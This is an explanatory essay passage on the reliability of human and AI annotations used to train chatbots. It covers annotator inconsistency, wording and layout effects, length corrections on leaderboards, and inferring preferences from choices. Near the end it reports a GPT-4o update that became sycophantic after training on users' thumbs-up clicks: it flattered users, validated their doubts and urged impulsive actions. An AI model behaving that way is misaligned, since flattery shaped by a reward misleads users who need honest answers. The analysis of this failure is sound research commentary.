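Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar requests and found seven pairs. They judged the two requests to be equivalent in three pairs and thought one was clearly more harmful in the other four. Across the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

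| Topic of the equivalent requests | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. That gap is hard to defend, since both requests involve disabling safety systems. But the average ratings also differ by 15 points, so many people may have noticed a difference that the researchers dismissed. One request is about increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The other is about maximizing power output, which someone who knows little about reactors could take for an engineering problem.

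The two requests about the app are not clearly equivalent either. One asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asks for detailed steps without that assurance. Ghafouri and colleagues decided, for a different pair about self-injury, that a stated wish to avoid harm makes a request less harmful. By that rule, the two app requests should get different ratings too. The researchers acknowledge that one person decided which pairs were equivalent and that independent checks would help.

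They also report that, across PluriHarms, 35.7% of all ratings of similar requests differed by 15 points or more, but this includes the four pairs in which the ratings should differ. In a later analysis, they found that 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who correctly rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. If these are not counted as inconsistent, the rate falls to about 20%.

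Ratings in the wrong order are better evidence of real inconsistency. In the four pairs with a clear difference, annotators rated the less harmful request more than 15 points above the more harmful one 7.9% of the time. One annotator rated a request for a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Her ratings could still reflect a slip or a misreading rather than the lack of an opinion. Seven pairs are also too few to show how often this happens with other content.

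### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency affects safety decisions. They report that for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful.

Their appendix gives smaller numbers. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 prompts when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The filter also removed half of the annotators, not just the worst ones.

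Some verdicts would probably change if one dropped a random half, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report this comparison. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, on which small panels are unreliable. If 60% of all annotators consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will disagree about it 43% of the time, even if every annotator is perfectly consistent.

The filter has a more basic problem because it doesn't use repeated items. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as child harm or privacy. The researchers then calculated for each annotator

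inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected for the same number of her ratings picked at random.

A low ratio counts as consistent. But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues had generated them to cover the whole range. An annotator who distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones will therefore have a higher variance within a theme than one who rates every request about children 90 without reading further.

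The half of annotators who were more consistent by this measure rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Across all annotators, the ratio correlated with the average harm rating at −.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. Strict annotators may instead look consistent because the scale ends at 100.

The ratio partly guards against this. If an annotator rates everything between 95 and 100, both variances are small, so her ratio is not especially low. The problem arises when only some of her ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose two annotators rate ten requests, five of which belong to a theme. Annotator B is 40 points stricter than annotator A on every request, but her ratings cannot go above 100.

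| | Requests in the theme | Other requests | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Annotator B | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 84 | 0.06 |

B seems far more consistent, though the two annotators differ only in strictness. If the other five requests also formed a theme, B's ratio for them would be 0.74 and her average 0.40, so she would no longer seem more consistent. In PluriHarms the themes describe kinds of harm, so harmless requests are less likely to belong to one. The scale's upper limit may therefore explain part of the correlation. One could check this by leaving out themes in which an annotator gave mostly ratings near 100.

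Random responding could also contribute, since it pulls averages toward 50, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if careful annotators averaged 70, about 65% of the other group would have to answer at random to bring its average down to 57.

Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate another objection, that better statistical models of noise could handle inconsistent annotators. They reply, fairly, that an absent opinion and an opinion that depends on wording need different treatment. They add that ordinary noise models cannot easily account for errors that lean in one direction. But a bounded scale can produce such errors even if annotators have no such tendency. They also say they don't yet know whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

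### What it costs to ask again

Planned repeats would settle many of these questions. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that repeats cost too much by arguing that even a small number helps. They propose repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, which cost another $250.

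Repeating items adds relatively little work when each annotator already rates many answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. But PRISM's participants rated only about 49 answers each on average, so they would have had to repeat about a third of them or more. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of an annotator's consistency. If she agrees with herself on 16 of 20 items, her true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 60% to over 90%. That may be enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank the others.

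Testing for sensitivity to wording costs more, because someone has to write pairs of equivalent prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 1,000 pairs would take two to four hours of skilled work, or at most about 14 seconds per pair. The problems with their own reactor and app requests suggest it would take far longer. The most thorough version, with retests after one or two weeks and interviews with annotators, would add at least 50% to the cost.

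Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether the effort is worthwhile if developers rely less on human feedback in the future, for example because programs can check more of a model's answers. They accept this may happen but note that human judgments remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

Developers would still have to decide what to do with choices that change when the question is repeated. As with the kidney patients, an annotator may switch between two chatbot answers because she finds them equally good. The Bradley-Terry model then correctly gives them equal rewards, and excluding her choices as non-attitudes would remove evidence of a tie. If she switches because she cannot judge the subject, the equal rewards are misleading. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish these cases, but letting her choose "equally good" or "cannot judge" might.

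## Changing the question, the format or the order in data collected for AI

An annotator may answer a question the same way every time she sees it but answer differently when the developer rewords it or moves it to another screen. Developers cannot detect this by repeating the question unchanged, so several teams have compared versions of the same task, as researchers did with Linda and the disease problem.

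### Points collected or good driving

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a task in which they knew the value of every outcome, as with the $2 card. Participants learned how a simulated delivery vehicle scores points on a grid, then saw pairs of short paths and chose one from each. In a simple version, the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the trip.

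Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. On one path, it makes three moves, picks up a coin and ends up six moves from the goal, with no more coins on the way there. On the other, it drives three moves straight toward the goal.

| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best possible final score | −2 − 6 + 50 = 42 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |

Someone who judges by the reward collected will prefer the coin path, while someone who judges by the quality of the decisions will prefer the direct path, because the vehicle loses three points by detouring for the coin and cannot regain them.

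An RLHF algorithm has to assume one of these rules to infer rewards from choices, and most assume that people compare the reward collected. If a participant picks the direct path because it is better driving, such an algorithm will get the rewards wrong. Both paths have three moves and differ only in the coin, so the algorithm will treat her choice as evidence that coins lower the score.

The two rules rarely lead to different judgments when an annotator assesses a single, complete chatbot answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more when developers train language models on longer tasks. An annotator who compares two unfinished pieces of work could judge what each has achieved so far or how sensibly each is proceeding.

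### Showing, teaching and rewording

The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a particular rule. In one experiment, they showed participants each path's points, or the points its decisions had thrown away, without telling them to use these numbers. In another, they taught participants to apply one of the rules and then asked a question that named the quantity, such as which path had the highest score so far. In the last, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

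The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each rule, with and without the attempt to encourage it.

| Method | Rule | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | Reward collected | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Showing the quantities | Quality of decisions | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Reward collected | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Quality of decisions | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Rewording the question | Reward collected | 54.8 | 65.2 |
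| Rewording the question | Quality of decisions | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Asking about "better decision-making" had no effect, perhaps because about 70% of choices already matched that rule when the question was neutral. The team had proposed several wordings and voted on which would work best, so even experts can misjudge how a question's wording will affect answers.

Rewording also failed to work as intended in a version with tunnels, which drop the vehicle at a random exit, so a good decision can turn out badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but the question instead made people's choices fit the quality of the decisions significantly better.

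The evidence for showing the quantities is the strongest, because that experiment had about 40 people in each group, while the others had only nine or ten. Each person made about 50 choices, and the significance tests treat these as independent, although one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The researchers excluded many people who failed checks of comprehension and attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in the control group but only 1 of the 11 who learned to judge decisions, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

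Training did not always carry over to a new task. Some participants learned a rule with the delivery vehicle and then judged a spaceship's paths under a different scoring system. Agreement with the reward rule rose from 60% to 86%, but agreement with the decision rule stayed at 73%. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people who had learned the decision rule reported more trouble concentrating.

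Rewards learned from the altered choices usually produced good driving more often than rewards learned from ordinary choices. The main exception was training people to count points. They followed the rule, as the algorithm assumed, but the learned rewards were poor because the comparisons lacked information the algorithm needed. Most of the paths had three moves, and adding a point to every move doesn't change the difference in score between two such paths. The choices therefore gave little evidence about whether moving earns or loses points, and if it earns them, a vehicle can keep scoring by never finishing. Adding 50 artificial comparisons, in which one path reached the goal early, improved the results.

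### Rating answers or choosing between them

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and choices for the same chatbot answers. People either rated an answer from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two, with the option of calling them equal. The researchers checked whether people chose the answer with the higher rating.

The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons. They contradicted each other outright in only 14.2% of comparisons, where one answer had the higher rating and people chose the other. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

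Much of this disagreement probably has little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's choices matched the majority choice of three others. They gave a full point for a match and half a point if only one side said "equal", and the score was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against choices in the same way gives 40.6 + 45/2, or about 63%. So ratings matched choices about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one uses a majority vote, but they suggest that many of the answers were simply close in quality.

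The format still affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People compared the selected answers with those of a stronger reference model, either by choosing the better one or by rating each. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the small model's win rate.

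| How people judged | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between answers | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating each answer | 5.0 | 4.3 |

A developer who evaluated the models with choices would conclude that training on choices was twice as effective, while one who used ratings would see no real difference, because a gap of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from chance with 553 prompts. The gap of 5.9 points is also close to the margin of error, but the same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

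One reason may be that ratings are coarse. About 80% of the answers scored above the middle of the scale, and people often gave a 7, so two good answers could easily tie. People may also look for different things when they rate answers than when they choose between them. In one example, those who chose preferred the denser answer and found the other dull, while those who rated marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. But according to the paper's abstract, denser answers tended to do better in ratings, so it is hard to draw a general rule from such examples.

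Newer studies confirm that comparisons pick up smaller differences, including unimportant ones. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings in both formats and agreed more when they compared two at a time. But the comparisons could not show how paintings from different categories measured up against each other. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that when AI models act as judges, comparisons exaggerate unimportant differences in tone or style.

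*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that one AI judge usually gave a speech recording the same score with and without added silence. When the judge had to compare the two versions, it picked the one with added silence only about 7% of the time, a preference that did not show up in the scores. Whether a developer should train on this preference depends on whether the silence matters to listeners. Higher agreement among judges would not show that it does, because they may all be reacting to the same trivial detail.

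### The same tweets on one screen or two

The layout of a task can change the labels people choose even when the definitions and the possible answers stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. The table shows the percentage of labels of each kind.

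| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

People applied both labels least often when the questions were on the same screen. There they could tick one box and move on, whereas separate screens made them answer each question. Seeing the labels side by side may also have led people to treat them as alternatives, though the instructions allowed both.

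When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they applied each label less often if it came in the second round. Kern and colleagues suggest that the annotators were getting tired. In an earlier study by Jacob Beck and others, order had a larger effect. Annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate version of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested each version on 750 other tweets with labels from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tweets with and without the label, so guessing scores 50%. For offensive language, the scores ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen layout to 80.2% for two screens with offensive language first. For hate speech, they ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

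These differences are modest, and a low score doesn't prove that a layout produces bad labels. Four fifths of the test labels came from layouts with separate screens, which put a model trained on the single-screen labels at a disadvantage. The single-screen labels were harder to predict for offensive language but the easiest for hate speech. Models also did no better on labels from the layout they had trained on, though one might expect them to if each layout had taught them a distinct idea of what counts as offensive.

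### AI annotators and the layout of the task

Task design also affects the labels produced by AI models, which increasingly replace human annotators. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, September 2026) compares how seven language models labeled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs. The designs varied whether the models answered the two questions together or separately, whether they saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether they had to state how confident they were.

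The researchers ran every design three times. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. Testing a model only by repeating the same design would therefore make its labels look more dependable than they are. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%.

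The models were more sensitive to design than people were. If we exclude the designs that asked for confidence, which the human annotators never saw, the models' spread between designs was 1.4 times the human figure for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech. These ratios are rough because the human and AI designs were not identical.

People's reactions were also a poor guide to the models' reactions. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive by 6 percentage points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among the models. Batching tweets increased hate-speech labels in three models and reduced them in four. Asking for confidence raised the share of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points, so developers who ask for it may get different labels than they otherwise would.

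Reiter and colleagues tested only two subjective labels and kept the wording of the definitions fixed. They did not test Claude or Gemini models, or designs where a model reasons step by step before answering, so their figures don't show how much design would matter for other models or for questions with clear factual answers.

### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

People can also answer differently when they are told what their answers are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

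These participants rejected unfair offers more often, even though it cost them money. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a report from the researchers' university, WashU, they kept doing so after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI. The report says the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each, with payouts of $1 to $6.

The researchers did not ask about motives. People may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair, or, as Kool told WashU, the situation may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In a follow-up by the same team, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They could profit by teaching it to accept low offers, but they still rejected unfair ones.

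An annotator who knows she is training a chatbot may answer as a teacher rather than as a user. She might enjoy a flattering reply but mark it down because she doesn't think chatbots should flatter people. Hiding the purpose would not necessarily reveal a truer preference, since her view of how chatbots should behave is also her own. If a developer combines her judgments with clicks from users thinking only of their own conversations, the data may contain answers to two different questions.

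### What annotators decide for themselves

Annotators also have to decide what "better" means when the instructions don't define it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom "alignment discretion", which includes weighing principles against each other. For example, when a user asks about his health, one annotator may put accuracy first and another may want to reduce his anxiety.

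To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues used two public datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. They took a list of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide which answer each principle favored. In 15% to 20% of pairs, some principles favored one answer and some the other, so annotators had to choose which principles to prioritize.

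In other pairs, at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, which Buyl and colleagues call a consensus. Human annotators went against the consensus 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset. In the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they went against it 14% to 20% of the time, depending on whether the question was about helpfulness, safety or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call these choices against the consensus arbitrary.

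That label is too strong. The researchers chose the principles, and neither dataset came with a full list of the principles its annotators had used. Anthropic says it largely let its annotators rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A "consensus" can also consist of one principle when the other 20 favor neither answer, and an annotator may have had a good reason that was not on the list. For example, an annotator asked which answer is more helpful should sometimes go against a principle about avoiding harm.

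The measure also depends on how GPT-4o interprets each principle, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-4o chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, because it was mostly agreeing with its own earlier judgments. The results show that annotators make many choices that no written rule explains, but they don't show that those choices are careless.

### Clarifying the question or steering the answer

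A change clarifies a question if it helps people answer what the researcher was already asking. It steers people if it substitutes another question or pushes them toward a particular answer. Telling participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study that a coin is worth a point clarifies the task. Asking them which path has the highest score so far replaces their preference with a calculation. Showing the scores without comment is somewhere in between, because people tend to assume that whatever a researcher shows them is relevant.

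Teaching people opposing rules can show whether training does more than help them express a view they already hold. After training, about 75% of choices matched whichever rule the researchers had taught. Training should not have worked so well for both rules if it had only helped people express an existing view. Participants also reported how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for the decision rule but only 4.2 for the reward rule, so many people were apparently applying a rule they only half accepted.

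This does little harm in a game, because the researchers set the rewards and can check whether an algorithm has recovered them. Most chatbot conversations have no known rewards to check against. If developers train annotators to follow a rule and then find that the rule predicts their choices, they have learned that the training worked, but not that people want chatbots to follow the rule.

The tweet layouts are harder to classify. Everyone had the same definitions, so no layout explained the task better than another. Kern and colleagues point out that if each tweet has one correct label, the differences between layouts are errors. If it doesn't, the layouts may be measuring slightly different things and may all be valid. Separate screens at least make annotators consider both questions, which is a reason to prefer them but does not prove that 59% of the labels should be "offensive" rather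 than 52%.

Developers are entitled to decide what they want to know. A company that wants to know which answers are accurate can define accuracy, train annotators to judge it and exclude those who ignore the instructions. It should then describe the results as judgments of accuracy, not as people's preferences. But the company should not be the only one to decide whether a new question captures what people want, because it writes the instructions and chooses the annotators, and it may choose people who already share its views. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers.

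Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to apply broad principles to particular cases. But others can review judges' decisions, and precedents develop slowly, case by case. An annotator usually records only a click, and a model trained on it can repeat her judgment in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues want developers to record the reasons for such choices and let people review them. Annotators could also say whether a revised question still lets them express their view, as the participants in the driving study did when they rated the rule they had learned.

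Sometimes developers can ask both questions instead of choosing one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket. A person can believe both that winning is better than losing and that buying the ticket was a mistake. The first belief is about the reward collected and the second is about the quality of the decision, so a single question about which outcome or decision is "better" would record only one of them.

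## When calling a judgment biased justifies overriding it

A developer may clarify the question, fix the scale and check that annotators understand the task, but still think they prefer the wrong answers. It can then train on their votes anyway or override them as biased. But a bias is a departure from a stated norm, and the developer may have chosen that norm itself. Bernheim and colleagues judge people only by their own standards. They call a choice improvable if a helper who had the same information as the chooser, fully knew her aims and was perfectly skilled at finding the best option would have chosen differently for her.

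### Failures of understanding, optimization and values

Someone who buys a sugary drink may not know how much sugar it contains or what sugar does to her health, which is a failure of understanding. She may know all this but miss the drink that suits her best because she looked at only two of the ten bottles on the shelf, which is a failure of optimization. Or she may understand everything and pick exactly the drink she wanted, but give too little weight to her health, which would be a failure of values.

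In symbols, a person should pick the option x from the available set X that maximizes u(F(x)), where F(x) stands for the consequences of x and u ranks consequences by her real objectives. A person who misunderstands the choice is wrong about X or F. A person who optimizes badly misses the maximum. A person who acts on values that differ from her real objectives maximizes another function, v, instead of u.

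Bernheim and colleagues argue that evidence can reveal misunderstandings and some failures of optimization, but can't prove a failure of values. People who say that others drink too much soda usually point to a failure of understanding, such as drinkers overlooking the risk of illness or how much an illness would affect their lives. If a drinker knows all the consequences and thinks the pleasure is worth it, repeating the facts doesn't prove her wrong.

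Even when people disown their own choices, the facts don't determine which of their conflicting wishes should count as theirs. For example, a smoker may buy cigarettes and say she wishes she didn't want them. Most people would treat the wish to quit as hers, rather than the wish to smoke, because they already think it is the better one.

A choice that could be improved is not always a mistake. A shopper who picks a familiar brand to save time may be acting sensibly, even though a helper with unlimited time could have found her something better.

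### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 Americans chose between bags of colored tickets. One bag might pay $23 for sure, and the other might give an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's average in half the tasks and a dollar below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would choose the sure amount half the time.

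The first test checks whether participants understood the choices. Before each choice, some participants filled in a table with the probability and payment for each ticket color. They took the sure amount 74% of the time, which is very cautious for such small stakes. If misunderstanding caused this caution, people who filled in the table correctly should have been less cautious. They were slightly more cautious, taking the sure amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% when the table contained an error.

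The same was true of a second pattern, the common ratio effect. Many people who prefer $23 for sure to an 80% chance of $30 switch to the riskier option when both chances are divided by five, leaving a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. This switch is inconsistent with standard theory. The share choosing the safer option fell by 15 percentage points when people had filled in the table correctly, but by only 8 points when they had not.

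But people can fill in the table correctly and still choose badly. The researchers measured how often this test misses such mistakes by using riskless versions of the tasks, in which one option paid more. People chose the smaller sum 11% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases they had filled in the table correctly. They may have distrusted their own arithmetic, since they tended to avoid the option that required a calculation.

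The second test treats people's own doubts as a sign of error. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They took the safe option 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50 and 78% of the time otherwise, so by this test the gambles look like the errors.

The third test is whether the same pattern appears in riskless tasks, as Oprea checked with his mirrors. People who made all their choices before seeing any tables took the counterpart of the safe option in 64% of riskless tasks. The correct figure was 50%, so by this test caution looks like the error.

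To find out why the tests disagreed, the researchers asked 600 other people to explain their doubts. In half of the lottery choices they explained, a main reason for doubt was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. People can have this worry even when they have chosen wisely. Only 22% of these choices had a main reason that implied a poor decision. The pattern in the riskless tasks came mostly from people who thought those tasks involved risk. When people were prominently reminded that these tasks involved no risk, 56% chose the "safe" option, compared with 77% in real lotteries.

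Checking understanding is therefore the most dependable of the three tests, although it misses some errors. Low confidence is a poor reason to discard an annotator's vote, since she may be unsure only because the two answers are about equally good.

### Letting people revise their own choices

A researcher can also let people judge their choices by their own standards. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had participants say which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. The participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. The main experiment involved 224 people in a laboratory, and another 500 took a shorter version online.

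Many people changed their lottery choices to fit the rules. An earlier version of the paper reported that a majority did, and concluded that most of the violations were mistakes. Nielsen told Caltech that economists normally infer that someone who picks apples over oranges prefers apples, and that it would sound crazy to tell that person they really like oranges more. In this experiment, however, the participants corrected their own choices.

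The design has a weakness similar to that of Plott and Zeiler's reminder about mug prices. Someone who learns that her answers conflict may feel that the researcher expects her to resolve the conflict, and changing a lottery choice is an obvious way to do it. She may also have endorsed the rule too quickly, because a rule can sound sensible in the abstract and lose its appeal once she sees what it forbids.

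The researchers mixed in control rules to guard against careless endorsement. In their appendix, they report that 60% of participants endorsed all six standard rules. Nearly two thirds endorsed none of the controls, but the rest accepted at least one, so an endorsement is good but not conclusive evidence of a person's standards.

### Why choices alone can't separate values from errors

Researchers who want machines to learn what people value often try to infer it from behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this is impossible without further assumptions if people can make systematic errors. They split behavior into a reward function, which records what a person values, and a planner, which contains all her biases and turns those values into actions, the only part an observer sees.

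Suppose a woman always picks tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. The table gives three explanations.

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more | Tea |
| 0 | 1 | Takes what she values less | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless of value | Tea |

Watching her for another ten years won't help, because all three explanations predict that she will choose tea every time. An assistant that brings her tea serves her perfectly if the first explanation is true and as badly as possible if the second is true. If it tosses a coin to choose the drink, it gets the drink wrong half of the time under either explanation. In general, if every reward function remains possible, no strategy can guarantee that the assistant's loss stays below half of the worst possible loss.

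The second explanation seems contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations would not exclude it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. The second explanation is the first with two signs reversed, one in the values and one in the way she chooses, so its program is barely longer. The third is about as short. A realistic account, in which she usually likes tea but sometimes orders out of habit or forgets that it keeps her awake, needs a longer program than any of them. Program length depends on the programming language, and their argument assumes a reasonable one, though nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable.

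An assumption about people rules out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The case of the $2 card relied on the assumption that people would rather have more money than less. The Bradley-Terry model relies on the assumption that annotators tend to choose the answer they value more. If they tended to choose the one they valued less, the same votes would imply the same rewards with their signs reversed.

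Other evidence helps, but using it also requires assumptions. If the woman told the assistant that she likes tea, it would have to assume that she is usually honest and knows her own taste, which hardly anyone would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. The difficulty is serious when two explanations are plausible and people disagree about which to assume, as with two corrections that developers make to human votes.

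### Correcting votes for length and formatting

On public chatbot leaderboards, longer answers with more formatting tend to win users' votes. Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, introduced a correction called style control. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the method, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer is

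P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz))), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Here β is a model's strength and γ is the effect of length on votes. The regression estimates both from all the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone. The full version has similar terms for formatting. Length had the largest effect, and *WorldPM* (2025), which trains reward models on public preference data, also found that length mattered more than formatting.

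Suppose model A wins 70% of the votes when its answers have 600 words and B's have 200, but only 56% when the answers are equally long. In the first case, z is (600 − 200)/800, or 0.5. A's lead in log-odds falls from 0.85 in that case to 0.24 at equal length, a difference of 0.61, so γ is about 0.61/0.5, or 1.2. The adjusted leaderboard would include only the 0.24 in A's lead.

Whether this is right depends on why voters chose the longer answers. The 56% figure is the better measure of A's quality if the extra 400 words were padding that made A look thorough, but the 70% figure is better if they contained a worked example that voters found useful.

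| | Extra words are padding | Extra words are useful |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 70% | 70% |
| Share that A deserves | 56% | 70% |
| Share after the correction | 56% | 56% |

The votes are identical in both columns, so the regression gives the same γ. More generally, γ is the sum of the value that comes with extra length and the undeserved credit that voters give to length. The votes determine only this sum, so collecting more of them would make the estimate of γ more precise but would not separate the two parts. The correction removes both parts.

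*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* presents style control as a way to answer "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" The question is reasonable, but its answer isn't automatically a better measure of quality than the original preferences. It can also be hard to say what a response would be like in another style. For example, an explanation of a proof might have to leave out a step to fit in 200 words.

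Image captions illustrate the problem. A longer caption may just use more words, or it may describe more of the picture, such as a dog in the background. *VisionArena* (2024) applied the same kind of correction to votes on models that answer questions about pictures, and the correction had a large effect on the captioning category.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) tested whether correcting votes from a French leaderboard for formatting made the rankings agree better with tests of what the models can do. Better agreement would suggest that the correction had removed a distortion. Instead, the correction slightly reduced agreement with every capability benchmark tested and slightly increased agreement with another voting site's rankings, though none of the differences was statistically decisive. The study also found that the features overlap. In one set of votes, bold text went with 20.4% higher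 odds of winning when the statistical model included only formatting, but with 11% higher odds once it also included length and language.

An experiment could separate the effect of padding from that of content. Editors could shorten an answer without removing any information, then show some voters the original and others the short version, each against the same competing answer. If the original won more often, voters would be rewarding length itself. Even that might be a preference, since some readers like a slower explanation. Until someone runs this experiment on the relevant kind of question, leaderboard operators can publish rankings with and without the length correction and explain what each measures, so readers can judge for themselves whether length should count.

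### The update that users liked

Developers have more reason to intervene in cases of flattery. A chatbot is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear when they need an honest answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

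The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

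That may well be true, but the users' approval also showed what they liked. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so the update failed by the company's own standard. OpenAI does not report whether the users who had liked the update changed their minds. Showing that their votes were also wrong by the users' own standards would require evidence that the users lacked information or were misled.

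A user whose chatbot calls her business plan brilliant probably lacks some information. She can judge whether the reply is pleasant and whether its suggestions make sense, but she sees only her own conversation, so she can't tell that the chatbot would have said the same about almost any plan. If she knew, she might value the compliment less.

### Misled or satisfied?

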